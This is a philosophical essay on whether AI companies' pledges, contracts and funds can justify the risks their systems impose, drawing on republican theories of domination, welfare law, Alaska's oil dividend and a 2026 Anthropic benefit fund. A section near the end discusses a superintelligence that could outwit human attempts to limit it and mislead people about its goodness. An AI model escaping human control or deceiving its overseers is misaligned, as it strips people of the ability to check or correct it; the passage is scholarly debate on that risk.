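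Others, including Endörfer, compare objections as they will be after the harm has happened. He does this when a harm is foreseeable, meaning that at least one person is close to certain to suffer it. Suppose an AI system is expected to injure 1,000 people, and $500,000 would fully compensate for each injury. One company has a 95% chance of paying all the victims and a 5% chance of paying none. A second company will certainly have the money, but it decides each case as it pleases and turns down 5% of them. Every victim has a 95% chance of payment from either company. But the second company will foreseeably leave about 50 people with nothing, and any of them could reject a principle that allowed this. Under the first company there will probably be no such people, and Endörfer accepts that contractualists of his kind may discount harms that are not foreseeable.

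So the first company could pass his test even if nobody could force it to pay. Courts that wrongly turned away 5% of valid claims would fail the test, just as the second company does. On this version of contractualism, the result depends on whether some victims can be expected to go unpaid.

Contractualists also allow people to object to a kind of conduct regardless of its consequences. In Endörfer's example, a man loads five of a revolver's six chambers, points it at people's legs, pulls the trigger and compensates anyone he hits. The people he aims at can reject a principle that permits this, even if he pays in full. If domination gives people the same kind of objection, as a republican might say, they would still have that objection when the payment is secured. The objection therefore would not explain why a secured payment can help justify a risk and an unsecured one cannot.

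The harm in the invented example is death, which Endörfer thinks money cannot compensate. If a million people each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, we should expect about 1,000 deaths. His theory would then forbid the system unless it prevented harms of comparable weight, even if the $50,000 for each person were locked in a bank vault. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, also treats the possibility of repair as a moral limit on large-scale risks. She wanted a principle strict enough to prevent catastrophes like those of the past without halting desirable progress.

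### Domination through the risk itself

The company controls the danger as well as the money, and Maheshwari and Nyholm think that power of this kind can be a wrong in its own right. They discuss the family in Chandler whose son was nearly hit by a self-driving car, and also cleaners in Amazon's San Francisco offices. In March 2020 the cleaners complained that the contractors who employed them had not told them that people with COVID-19 had used the rooms they were sent to clean. Amazon had kept its technology and finance staff informed and protected. Ms Carrion, who was in a similar position at Citigroup, asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" She did not catch the virus, but she still seems to have had a serious complaint.

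Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that four earlier explanations of such complaints are incomplete. Aaron James says that people have an interest in avoiding risks they do not control. On his view, someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend sets back that interest even if the gun does not go off. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that he does not explain what is wrong with another person having that control. Kumar says that a drunk driver fails to keep the danger within limits that a pedestrian is entitled to expect. He also describes the driver as taking the pedestrian's life in his hands, but they point out that his explanation does not use this idea.

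John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path. The traps remove safe options, and whoever lays them presumes an authority over the other person's life that he does not have. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the problem in Carrion's case was that her employers actually had power over her safety, not that they presumed to have it. A contributor to Jotwell objects that Oberdiek's account seems to imply that a device that will kill you if you leave your chair is much worse than a gunman who will shoot you if you stay in it. The gunman removes only one option while the device removes all the others, but it is hard to believe that this makes the device much worse.

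Maria Paola Ferretti, like Carter and Kramer, measures freedom by the combinations of options open to a person, and thinks risk is wrong when it removes too many of those combinations. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that risk can do this, but object that she considers only the effect on people's options and overlooks the power that somebody is exercising over those people.

On their own account, imposing a risk is dominating when it makes people's safety depend on someone who can endanger them at will and with impunity, or when it is a use of such power. The companies testing self-driving cars had moved from states such as California to Arizona, where the rules were laxer, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. A swimming coach also exposes her pupils to some danger, but she does not dominate them if they can easily find another coach. The party imposing the risk is usually the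 more powerful, though two drunk drivers who endanger each other may do so as equals, each dominating the other.

Kovner (2018), in *Imposing Risks*, had already argued that putting people at risk can create a relationship of domination in Pettit's sense. He adds that it can be exploitation, when one party takes unfair advantage of another's vulnerability. An AI company might put its most dangerous system in a poor district because the residents would settle for a small payment. Making the payment legally binding would not make this less exploitative.

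One of the three objections Maheshwari and Nyholm consider is that employers already dominate their workers, so the risk may be only a symptom of that domination. They answer that a boss who already controlled a cleaner's hours gains a new kind of power by controlling whether she gets ill. This objection hardly arises for the invented company, which may have had no dealings with the people it endangers.

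Another objection is that the account condemns too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park endangers passers-by without asking them, and so does everyone who drives. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that any domination in these cases is a reason against the activity, but that the activity's benefits often outweigh it. They do not think Carrion's wages outweighed her complaint, or that the boy's family would lose their complaint if self-driving cars eventually benefited them.

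The last objection is that the account condemns too little. It does not explain what is wrong with smoking around one's children or with He Jiankui's experiment in editing the genes of two baby girls, because Pettit's theory is about how adults should treat one another. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that risks can be wrong for other reasons, and suggest that a more general principle may lie behind all of them. Maheshwari has since defended such a view in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, partly because the wrongness of risking a harm seems connected with the wrongness of causing it.

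Their reply about driving is in tension with their earlier claim that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever benefits the risk brings. The reply is the better position, since benefits surely help justify driving. But it commits them to weighing benefits against domination, as the mixed view does. They do not say how heavily domination should weigh, and nothing in their account excludes a benefit merely because its recipients cannot enforce it.

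Their account is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks a secured payment would settle the matter. Suppose the invented company puts $50,000 for each exposed person into a trust it cannot touch, and the trustees pay everyone in January. In February the company switches to a more powerful system that doubles the danger, and nobody can stop it. Each exposed person has $50,000 more but is as much at the company's mercy as before. As Maheshwari and Nyholm say, people may still be dominated after they are compensated.

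The power to repeat a risk matters a great deal when the risks accumulate. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses Scott Aaronson's statement that he would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from continuing to develop AI, because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% chance, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Someone who thought the benefits justified one release would still have a strong interest in who decided whether to make the other 34.

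### Compensation, consent and control

Robert Nozick suggested that people may impose risks on others without asking permission if they commit in advance to fully compensating anyone they harm. Full compensation, as he defines it, leaves the victim no worse off than if the harm had not happened. The invented company does not meet this condition, since it has not committed to anything.

Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, argues that even a firm commitment to compensate people is not enough to justify putting them at risk. People who would not mind being harmed and compensated have not thereby consented to it, even though you may borrow your partner's umbrella because you know he wouldn't mind. Hayenhjelm imagines a voter who has read only one candidate's policies and, for the moment, prefers that candidate. Nobody may take away her vote and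 count her preference instead, because it is for her to decide when she knows enough to choose.

She also imagines a bully who repeatedly violates someone's rights and pays in full each time. He seems to be buying permission. Peter Railton similarly criticized Nozick for treating compensation as just a price for pursuing one's own ends. Not everyone thinks a duty to pay must work like this. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, Keating defends strict liability, under which people must pay for certain harms even if they were not careless. He describes breaking this duty as a conditional wrong. On this reading, the wrong is harming someone without compensating them, so the payment is owed to the victim rather than a fee for harming her.

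Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can right a wrong afterwards if it expresses real regret and an intention not to do the same again. A company cannot offer such compensation in advance for something it means to keep doing. She leaves compensation a smaller role. If everyone has agreed to a nuclear power plant, for example, paying the people who live beside it can make the arrangement fairer.

Ferretti's *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation* gives a qualified defence of paying everyone exposed to pollution before anyone falls ill. A levy on polluters would fund the payments, which would improve the prospects of people whose lives the risk has made worse. Because the levy is compulsory, polluters could not choose to stop paying. But people living near a factory could receive the money every year and still have no say in what the factory emits.

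Häggström compares Sam Altman of OpenAI with a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike Altman, the driver asks his passengers first. Altman could hardly give everyone on Earth a veto, so Häggström thinks AI companies need the public's collective consent, through elections in which voters understand the risks and AI is a central issue. He thinks no such elections have taken place.

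Consent is also different from control. People could agree to a risk in a referendum and then have no way to stop the company when it became more dangerous. Someone who votes against a project and loses has not consented to it but may still share control over it. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving people exposed to a risk a part in decisions and a way to challenge those decisions. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton likewise wants individuals to have some "counter-control" over technology companies. No payment gives people this kind of control, even if the payment is secured.

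### A large pledge or a small contract

One can compare the three views by what each would count towards justifying the same risk. The expected loss is still $10,000 for each person. One company pledges $50,000 and has an unusually high chance of paying, 90%. Another signs a binding contract to pay $12,000, but there is a 5% chance that it will go bankrupt and not pay. A third offers no money, but its system has led to a new drug that several manufacturers sell.

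| | Discounting view | Entitlement-only view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 pledge | $45,000 | Nothing | $45,000, less the cost of any domination |
| $12,000 contract | $11,400 | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| New drug on sale | Its expected value | Nothing, since nobody has a right to it | Its expected value, less the cost of any domination |

On the discounting view, both payments cover the expected loss, and the pledge is much better than the contract. On the entitlement-only view, only the contract covers the loss, and the company offering it would not strengthen its case by adding a $50,000 pledge. A defender of this view can say that the added pledge would be generous and that people should welcome it, just as one can welcome a burglar's returning half the silver. But the burglar had no case for the theft to begin with, whereas the question here is whether the benefits give the company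 a case for imposing the risk.

On the mixed view, the answer depends on the person. The pledge is worth the full $45,000 to the dentist, who can manage without the money. It is worth less to a woman who will lose her home without the money, because her dependence subjects her to domination. The pledge is still better for her than the contract unless the domination is at least as bad as losing $33,600, the difference between the two expected payments.

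No market puts a price on that cost, and her own estimate, like Daniel's, may be unreliable. This is the mixed view's main weakness. But when the gap between two offers is this large, a rough judgement may be enough. If the pledge were for $14,000, its discounted value would be $12,600, only $1,200 more than the contract, and even a small cost of domination could reverse the verdict.

### If the exposed prefer the pledge

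Suppose a thousand people live near the system, and 900 of them vote for the $50,000 pledge over the $12,000 contract, knowing that the company might not keep its pledge. It seems paternalistic for a philosopher to tell them that the pledge can't help justify the risk.

A defender of the entitlement-only view can point out that the residents voted only on which offer they preferred. Someone who prefers the pledge to the contract may still prefer being in no danger to having either. The residents may also have come to expect little. Hayenhjelm warns that people who are repeatedly wronged may begin to doubt their own worth and accept less and less in compensation. And under the entitlement-only view, anyone may still take the money, but the company is limited in what it can say to defend endangering people who have not agreed.

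These replies are fair, but they do not address the hardest version of the case. Suppose the residents take independent advice, are free to refuse both offers, and vote by 900 to 100 to let the system run in return for the pledge. A regulator who applied the entitlement-only view might let the company proceed with a $12,000 contract but not with the pledge. That would be paternalistic. If security is required to protect the residents, it is strange to enforce the requirement against their considered wishes and leave them with terms they think worse.

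The better response is to let the people exposed to the risk waive the requirement. The 100 who voted against have not consented, but they may have no complaint of domination if they had an equal vote and can reopen the question when circumstances change. The company is then acting on terms that the residents control. The waiver helps only because the residents could have said no. If the company would have switched on the system whatever the result, the vote was only a survey of which kind of payment they preferred.

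### Medicines that nobody has pledged

The drug in the table is the case that most damages the entitlement-only view. Suppose it reduces each exposed person's chance of dying by 3 in 1,000. In a population of a million, we would expect the system to kill 1,000 people and the drug to save 3,000. People buy the drug at a price they can afford, as they buy aspirin, but nobody has promised it to them and no law gives them a right to it. A strict defender of the view has to say that those 3,000 lives do nothing to justify the risk.

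That is very hard to believe, and it is not how people usually think about risks. Endörfer discusses Aaron James's example of letting ambulances break traffic rules. Ambulances sometimes kill people, but James thinks we accept the practice because each of us has a good chance of needing an ambulance. Endörfer adds that we should reconsider the practice if ambulances killed more people than they saved, and that they should not run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. Neither argument depends on whether patients have a legal right to an ambulance. The case for the drug is similar if the drug reaches the people in danger. If they could not afford it, they would be more like the Amish farmer under the flight path.

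A defender could retreat to the narrower view that benefits do not count if the company imposing the risk can withdraw them at its discretion. The drug would then count, because several manufacturers sell it and the company could not stop them, but the $50,000 pledge still would not. This view is much closer to what republicans care about than a rule that excludes every benefit people cannot claim by right.

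But suppose the company holds the patent, is the only seller and could withdraw the drug tomorrow. It has no reason to, since the drug is profitable, and the drug has saved 3,000 lives. The narrower view implies that these lives no longer count, just because one company makes the drug instead of several. On the mixed view they do count, and patients' dependence on a single seller for a medicine they need to survive is a separate complaint. Licensing the drug to other manufacturers would address that complaint without changing the patients' treatment.

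## What makes a benefit a secured entitlement

The invented company could send everyone it endangers a certificate of entitlement to the $50,000. The certificates would change very little if the company could cancel them or nobody could make it pay. Republican theory suggests that a benefit should meet seven conditions to count as a secured entitlement.

1. People can tell who holds the claim. A promise to "everyone affected" leaves the company to decide who was affected, and someone it leaves out cannot easily show that it has wronged her.
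2. The terms fix an amount or a formula. A company that owes people "a fair share" can say it has kept its word after paying them $5.
3. Someone other than the giver can enforce the claim. Otherwise the recipients can only appeal to the giver's conscience, as Daniel has to do with his friendly letter.
4. The giver cannot end the benefit or rewrite its terms alone. A right that the company can cancel on a month's notice protects people for a month.
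5. The giver has already set assets aside. Ruth could win in court and still get nothing if her company had gone bankrupt.
6. Recipients can contest decisions about their own cases. Somebody has to decide who qualifies, and that person may make mistakes or bear a grudge.
7. The people whom the enforcer serves have some control over it. If they have none, they may only have exchanged one master for another.

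Pettit would insist on the last condition, but Lovett probably would not, because he thinks it is enough for effective public rules to constrain the powerful party. A company that controls its own accounts can make itself unable to pay, for instance by moving its profits to a subsidiary that owes nobody anything. Setting assets aside, outside the company's control, removes that power. It may also improve the odds of payment, but a discounter would count that anyway.

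A benefit can meet a condition partly, as Nadia's contract meets the third. Some conditions matter much more than others in a given case, so adding them up to get a score would be a mistake. For example, a government that can raise taxes may not need to set money aside, but a claim that nobody can enforce is worth little more than a pledge, even if its formula is precise.

### Welfare as a right

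Governments have much more experience than companies of turning help into a right. Goodin (1985), in *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, defended state welfare against people who wanted the poor to be more self-reliant, which he thought meant in practice relying on their families. He considered dependence on a family more objectionable than equally heavy dependence on the state, because a family has to have discretion over what it gives, while officials who administer welfare rights need not have any. A widow who lives on $800 a month from her son has to consider how he will react if she remarries. If she gets the same $800 from a state pension whose rules ignore marriage, the clerk must pay her whether or not she remarries.

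Goodin says only that officials *need not* have discretion, and in practice they often do. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what New York had to do before it stopped someone's welfare payments. Officials had cut off Juan DeJesus because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. Altagracia Guzman said she was in danger of losing her payments for failing to help the city sue her estranged husband. DeJesus got his money back the day after he filed his complaint, but nobody had settled whether he had to accept the counselling.

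By then the city had adopted a procedure that gave recipients seven days' notice, with reasons, and let them send a written statement to a more senior official. If the official agreed with the original decision, the payments stopped at once. Recipients could have a full hearing afterwards, and the state would repay whatever it had wrongly withheld.

The Court decided that the hearing had to take place before welfare payments stopped. Someone living on welfare has nothing else to live on while she waits, and having to spend her days looking for food makes it harder to challenge the decision. She must be able to speak in person, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she can find one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have helped make the decision under review, and must give reasons.

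The Court called welfare a "statutory entitlement" for people who qualify, and "not mere charity". The hearing gives them the kind of standing that Daniel lacks, but it protects them only against officials who misapply the rules. Congress could still change the rules, and in 1996 it replaced one of the two programmes in the case, Aid to Families with Dependent Children. Good rules also don't guarantee that officials will follow them. New York was supposed to hold its full hearings within 10 working days of a request and decide within another 12, but the Court noted that officials did not meet these deadlines.

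A basic income, which pays everyone a regular sum whatever they earn or do, would make most such hearings unnecessary. No caseworker would have reason to ask about Guzman's husband. Lovett (2009), in *Domination and Distributive Justice*, argues that anyone who wants to minimise domination should support some form of unconditional basic income. Pettit (2007) also defended basic income on republican grounds, in "A Republican Right to Basic Income?"

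Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, explains why a basic income is attractive. If the payment is unconditional, officials lose their immediate power over recipients, and if people can live on it, employers lose some of theirs. Alex Gourevitch objects that workers would still depend on employers for the other valuable things work provides besides wages. This is a fair objection to the claim that basic income is a complete remedy for domination, but it does not make the income itself less secure. A greater threat to its security is that somebody still has to decide each year how much to pay.

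### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. As the Alaska Supreme Court recounts in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least 25% of the state's royalties and certain other mineral revenues. Governor Jay Hammond proposed the fund to save some of the money for future generations and to curb wasteful spending. The state can invest the fund's principal but would need another constitutional amendment to spend it. Investment income goes into a separate account, which the legislature can spend.

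A statute sets the formula for the dividend. Officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21% of the total and transfer half of the result to a dividend account. They then divide the money equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $13 billion over five years, 21% would be $2.73 billion, and about $1.37 billion would go to dividends.

In May 2016 the legislature approved a transfer of about $1.362 billion, in line with the formula. In June Governor Bill Walker used his power to veto individual budget items to cut the transfer by 49%, to $695.65 million. Overriding the veto required the votes of three-quarters of the legislators, who met in July but did not vote on an override. Each eligible resident received $1,022, about half the expected amount, so a family of four lost roughly $4,000.

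Walker called the veto by far his most difficult decision as governor and said it was necessary to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). In the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), the state's attorney general referred to a continuing fiscal crisis.

Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the state should pay the dividend automatically, so that no governor could veto it (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017). The state constitution forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund, and the plaintiffs thought it covered the fund's income too. But the Alaska Supreme Court held that the exception covers money going into the fund, not money coming out, so the dividend has to "compete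 for annual legislative funding" with other state spending.

Residents could easily have believed that the transfer was compulsory, since the statute was worded that way and the court itself had called it automatic in a 1994 case about a different question. But state lawyers had warned since the early 1980s that an automatic transfer might be unconstitutional, which is apparently why the legislature had approved the transfer every year. The state, like the employer who has paid a Christmas bonus for twenty years, had never given up its power to pay less.

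| Condition | Alaska's dividend in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Identified holders | Met: people resident in the state for the whole qualifying year, with some exceptions |
| Amount or formula | Partly met: the statute has a formula, but the budget can provide less |
| Outside enforcer | Partly met: independent judges heard the case but found no right to the full sum |
| No withdrawal by the giver alone | Not met: the state can pay less, and the governor can cut the payment unless three-quarters of legislators override him |
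| Assets set aside | Partly met: the constitution protects the principal but not the income that pays for dividends |
| A way to contest decisions | Met: the plaintiffs could challenge the veto in court, although they lost |
| Enforcer under the holders' control | Mostly met: the judges apply a constitution that voters can amend |

The dividend is therefore not a secured entitlement, even though the fund behind it is well protected. Alaskans can be confident that the fund will exist in twenty years, but not that it will pay them any particular sum. An AI company could similarly make its benefits look secure by placing a large sum in a fund it can't take back, while still deciding each year how much of the income to hand out.

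Walker did not necessarily dominate anyone by using his veto. He reduced the total, which the state then divided equally, so he could not single out a critic for a smaller payment. Voters could also remove him from office. A resident who lost $1,000 could see the loss as the tough luck that Pettit thinks citizens must sometimes accept from a government they share control of. Recipients could not vote out the head of a company who made the same cut.

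The constitution's ban on reserving revenue can also be defended on republican grounds. The delegates who wrote it considered such arrangements "a fiscal evil" because they took control of spending away from the elected legislature and governor. If the voters of 1976 had fixed the dividend forever, they would have protected Alaskans from governors like Walker, but they would also have prevented Alaskans in 2016 from deciding that schools needed the money more. Securing a benefit more firmly gives later generations less control over it. A reasonable compromise is to write the formula into the constitution, where it could be changed with the voters' approval but not by a governor alone.

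### The state as the new master

If a government collected the invented company's $50,000 payments and distributed them, the people exposed to the company's risks would no longer depend on its goodwill, but officials and legislators would have power over the money. According to Cockburn, Carole Pateman similarly thought that many women had to choose between dependence on a patriarchal family and dependence on a paternalistic welfare state. Guzman's case shows how dependence on the state can lead back to dependence on the family. Welfare let her live without her husband's money, but the city still wanted her to take part in suing him.

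Goodin's comparison suggests how to limit the problem. The state can publish exact rules, give people a hearing before it stops paying them, and attach as few conditions as possible. A donor who did all this would give up the discretion that makes him a donor. These measures work better against officials than against a legislature that wants to save money. Against the legislature, people have to rely on their votes and on whatever the constitution protects. Kolodny would say that one vote gives a person no real control, and he has a point. But a cut that applies to everyone gives many voters the same reason to resist it, whereas someone a company drops may be the only person with a reason to object.

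Some theorists distrust even a constitutionally guaranteed basic income. They would prefer the state to subsidise and regulate many private providers of support, so that no single body had so much power over the poor. Someone who fell out with one charity could go to another in a city with twenty, but in a village with only one she would be as dependent on it as the widow is on her son. The state would also still decide which charities to subsidise. The proposal may work better for services such as job training, where people benefit from a choice of provider, than for cash payments, which are the same whoever makes them.

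### People outside the country

The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* lived in New York, and the U.S. Supreme Court spoke of America's commitment to the wellbeing of all persons "within its borders". Alaska pays its dividend only to residents. The state planned to base each person's payment on how long they had lived there, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. So a newcomer to Anchorage could rely on a court that the state had to obey. A fisherman across the border in Canada had no claim to the dividend, and few people would think he should have one, because the oil did not belong to him.

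Someone endangered by a foreign AI system has a much better case than the fisherman. Suppose the invented company is American and half the people it puts at risk live in Kenya. Congress gives the Americans a legal right to their $50,000 and leaves the Kenyans with the pledge. On the entitlement-only view, the payments would help to justify the risk to the Americans but not to the Kenyans. On the discounting view, the Kenyans' pledge would still count, but probably for less than before, because the company would have little to fear from breaking a promise to people who cannot sue it or vote for the politicians who regulate it.

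The company could give the Kenyans a contractual claim, for instance by binding itself to share windfall profits with people it names. They could then sue in an American court. But they could not vote for Congress, which could restrict such lawsuits without consulting them. A treaty might make that harder, though they would then depend on their own government to press their case and pass on the money. An international fund in which they had a vote would give them more control, but it would probably need American courts to make the company pay.

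All of these arrangements are better than a pledge, but none gives the Kenyans as much security as the Americans have. So it is a mistake to assume that a law protecting the company's fellow citizens secures the benefits for everyone in danger. Pledges to benefit "humanity" make this mistake especially likely, because most of humanity lives outside whichever country can enforce them.

### When the enforcer is too weak

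A court order is useless if nobody can make the company obey it. A company powerful enough to get the law changed could escape the order, like the rulers Acemoglu describes. A government may also be too dependent on a company to confront it. If hospitals, the tax office and the army all ran on one company's AI system, ministers might hesitate to enforce a judge's order that the company pay each exposed person $50,000.

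Superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, is the extreme case. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since worked on how to make such a system friendly, so that it would keep caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that success would not solve the problem. People's freedom would still depend on the system's goodwill, just as a pet can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it.

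Sparrow thinks it would not be enough for a friendly system to ask people what they wanted and listen to the answer. Citizens can be free under a government because it has to justify itself in terms they accept, and because they can check it if it fails to, ultimately by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, people would have no such check.

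Some researchers hope to guarantee that an AI system would never want to act against human interests. Sparrow replies that a system able to harm people if it ever wanted to would still dominate them, so only a design that made the desire impossible would preserve their freedom. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be a genuine agent. Making its aims unchangeable could also make any mistake in them permanent.

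He concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He allows that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become an AI's pets. But because they would be giving up their freedom, he thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed".

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. God could interfere in anyone's life, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. Sparrow denies that benevolence removes domination, so God's goodness makes no difference. If Sparrow's argument shows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, it also seems to show that they should not want God to exist. Luck argues that anyone who finds this hard to accept should question the assumption that people ought to want as much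 freedom as possible.

Luck imagines a future in which new technology has made humanity decadent and fearful, and people decide to destroy alien civilisations before they can become a threat. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them go ahead, while one that could do so when it was right would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity. He also cites Anca Gheaus's view that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would make adequate care and intimacy impossible. He thinks people should want "optimal freedom", meaning as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for someone to interfere for the right reasons.

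The alien example shows that it can be good for someone to be able to stop people from committing an atrocity, but not that the same agent should have discretion over everybody's income. The comparison with God also has a weakness, because Luck's definition of God entails perfect goodness, whereas people would have to judge from evidence whether a machine was good, and it might be clever enough to mislead them. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

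If Sparrow is right, nobody could hold a secured entitlement against a superintelligence beyond human control. A benefit might appear to meet all seven conditions, with named holders, a trust full of assets and a respected court, but it would last only as long as the system left these arrangements alone. The same would be true of entitlements against a company or a government, such as an Alaskan's dividend, if the system could stop people from enforcing them. His argument does not extend to AI systems that people can still overrule. If a government used one to calculate dividends, and courts could correct it, recipients might be quite secure.

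Luck accepts that the superintelligence would dominate people, so his reply does not restore the entitlement. He argues that life under a good enough master could still be worth having. On the mixed view, this is a reason to weigh the system's benefits against the domination. Sparrow and Luck therefore disagree mainly about how much weight the loss of freedom deserves. On the entitlement-only view, Luck's argument cannot justify the risk of building the system, because its benefits would be gifts however reliably they came.

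Companies can do more to secure benefits if they act while they are still weaker than courts and governments. A transfer of shares this year is easier to enforce than a promise to transfer them once the company is the richest in the world. But an early transfer protects people only if institutions remain strong enough to defend it, and no contract can guarantee that they will.

### What security costs

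A company that must make binding promises may promise less, or nothing, and may choose more carefully whom it makes promises to. Justice Hugo Black gave a similar warning in his dissent in *Goldberg*. He predicted that if officials could not stop payments quickly, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before starting them, so many people would never get onto the rolls and others would remain destitute while they waited. He also thought the government would have to keep paying people who did not qualify and could never repay the money. The majority thought quick hearings would keep the expense down, but the incentive Black described is real.

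A fixed claim can also be too rigid. If a fund has to pay the same amount after ten bad years as after ten good ones, it may run out, leaving nothing for people who were too young to collect. Alaska's formula reduces this danger by averaging income over five years and limiting the transfer to what the earnings account can cover. Walker defended his veto on similar grounds, claiming that it protected later dividends. He may have been right about the finances, but the fund's rules could have provided for a shortage, for example by lowering the payment automatically whenever the state's reserves fell below a certain level. Residents would then have borne the same loss without depending on his judgement.

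Sometimes the simplest way to secure a benefit is to hand it over. A woman who will lose her home in March is better off with $10,000 in February than with an enforceable right to $20,000 in December. Once the money is in her account, she doesn't need a court to enforce the company's promise.

The choice is harder when people need a regular income. Suppose the company can afford either to pay 10,000 people $1,000 a month for as long as its profits last, or to guarantee 4,000 people the same payment for life. If the law allowed only guaranteed payments, the other 6,000 would get nothing. The company could instead pay all 10,000 and give each of them an enforceable right to twelve months' notice before it stops. The translator who relies on her $1,000 could then criticise the company knowing that she had at least another year's rent. To make the right secure, the company would have to set aside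 $120 million that it could not take back, enough to pay everyone for that year.

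## Judging the pledges AI companies made in 2026

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, a month before its initial public offering, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would hold some of its stock. Anthropic wrote that, subject to stockholder approval, 5% of its shares "will be committed today". Its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above "a set baseline". The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. The announcement's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI makes less stable.

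The phrase "committed today" can obscure the condition that stockholders must approve the plan, and lead readers to count shares that may not have been transferred. The summary line of AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reads "Anthropic is dedicating 5% of its shares" and omits the condition, though other coverage, such as KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, included it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) still described the stock as pledged on 16 November, three days before trading began. It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the plan since then, so it is safest to treat the 5% as a pledge until a company filing records both the approval and the transfer.

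Stockholder approval may not be much of an outside check. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares, a single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. If the plan needs only an ordinary majority and the vote takes place after the IPO, the co-founders can pass or block it by themselves. In any case, the people whom the company's AI puts at risk have no vote unless they own stock.

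A board of seven decides whether to add the extra 2%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the power to elect a majority of the directors, but Ortutay's account of the filing describes limits on that power. The trust elects three directors directly, and ordinary stockholders, among whom the co-founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trustees also choose their own successors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. So if the board declined to add the 2%, the public could not vote anyone out.

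Even a completed transfer could leave Anthropic in control of the shares, because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Giving shares to it is a little like moving money into another of your own bank accounts and labelling the account "charity", though you may well intend to leave the money there. Unless the fund's founding documents give control to somebody else, Anthropic can choose and replace the people who run it. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had yet to disclose who would oversee the fund or receive its support.

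### What 5% of Anthropic is worth

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, which made 5% of the company worth about $48 billion, or roughly $6 for each of the world's eight billion people. Shares sold for $83 each in the IPO (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026) and the 5% at $75 billion, or about $9 a person. By the end of the first day of trading, the share price was $97.17 and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), which made the 5% worth about $88 billion, or $11 a person.

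Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, reported on 24 November that the shares had fallen below $83 after four trading days. A loss of nearly $500 billion takes nearly $25 billion off a 5% stake. The $75 billion figure is therefore good enough for rough calculations but not for planning.

The baseline for the extra 2% matters even more than a bad week on the stock market. If the baseline is the May valuation, the company was already worth 55% more at its IPO, so the board could raise the stake from 5% to 7%, or $105 billion. If it is the IPO valuation, the stake stays at 5%, or $75 billion. The announcement does not specify the baseline, so the public cannot tell whether the board could add the extra $30 billion, and the board may add nothing in either case.

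A fund also couldn't turn all its shares into cash at once without driving down the price. At the IPO price, 5% of the company is about 900 million shares, compared with 1.127 billion in the IPO itself, the largest ever. Mowshowitz notes that there will be no dividends, so the fund would have to sell or give away shares before it could help anyone. Alaska's oil fund, by contrast, pays its dividend out of earnings.

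Holding the benefit in company stock compensates for some harms better than others. If Anthropic's software replaces a great many workers, the company will probably be doing well, so the fund would be worth most when those workers needed it. But the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI stocks still bear the risks of an AI downturn. In a crash, they could lose their jobs or savings in the same month that the fund lost most of its value.

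### The co-founders' 80%

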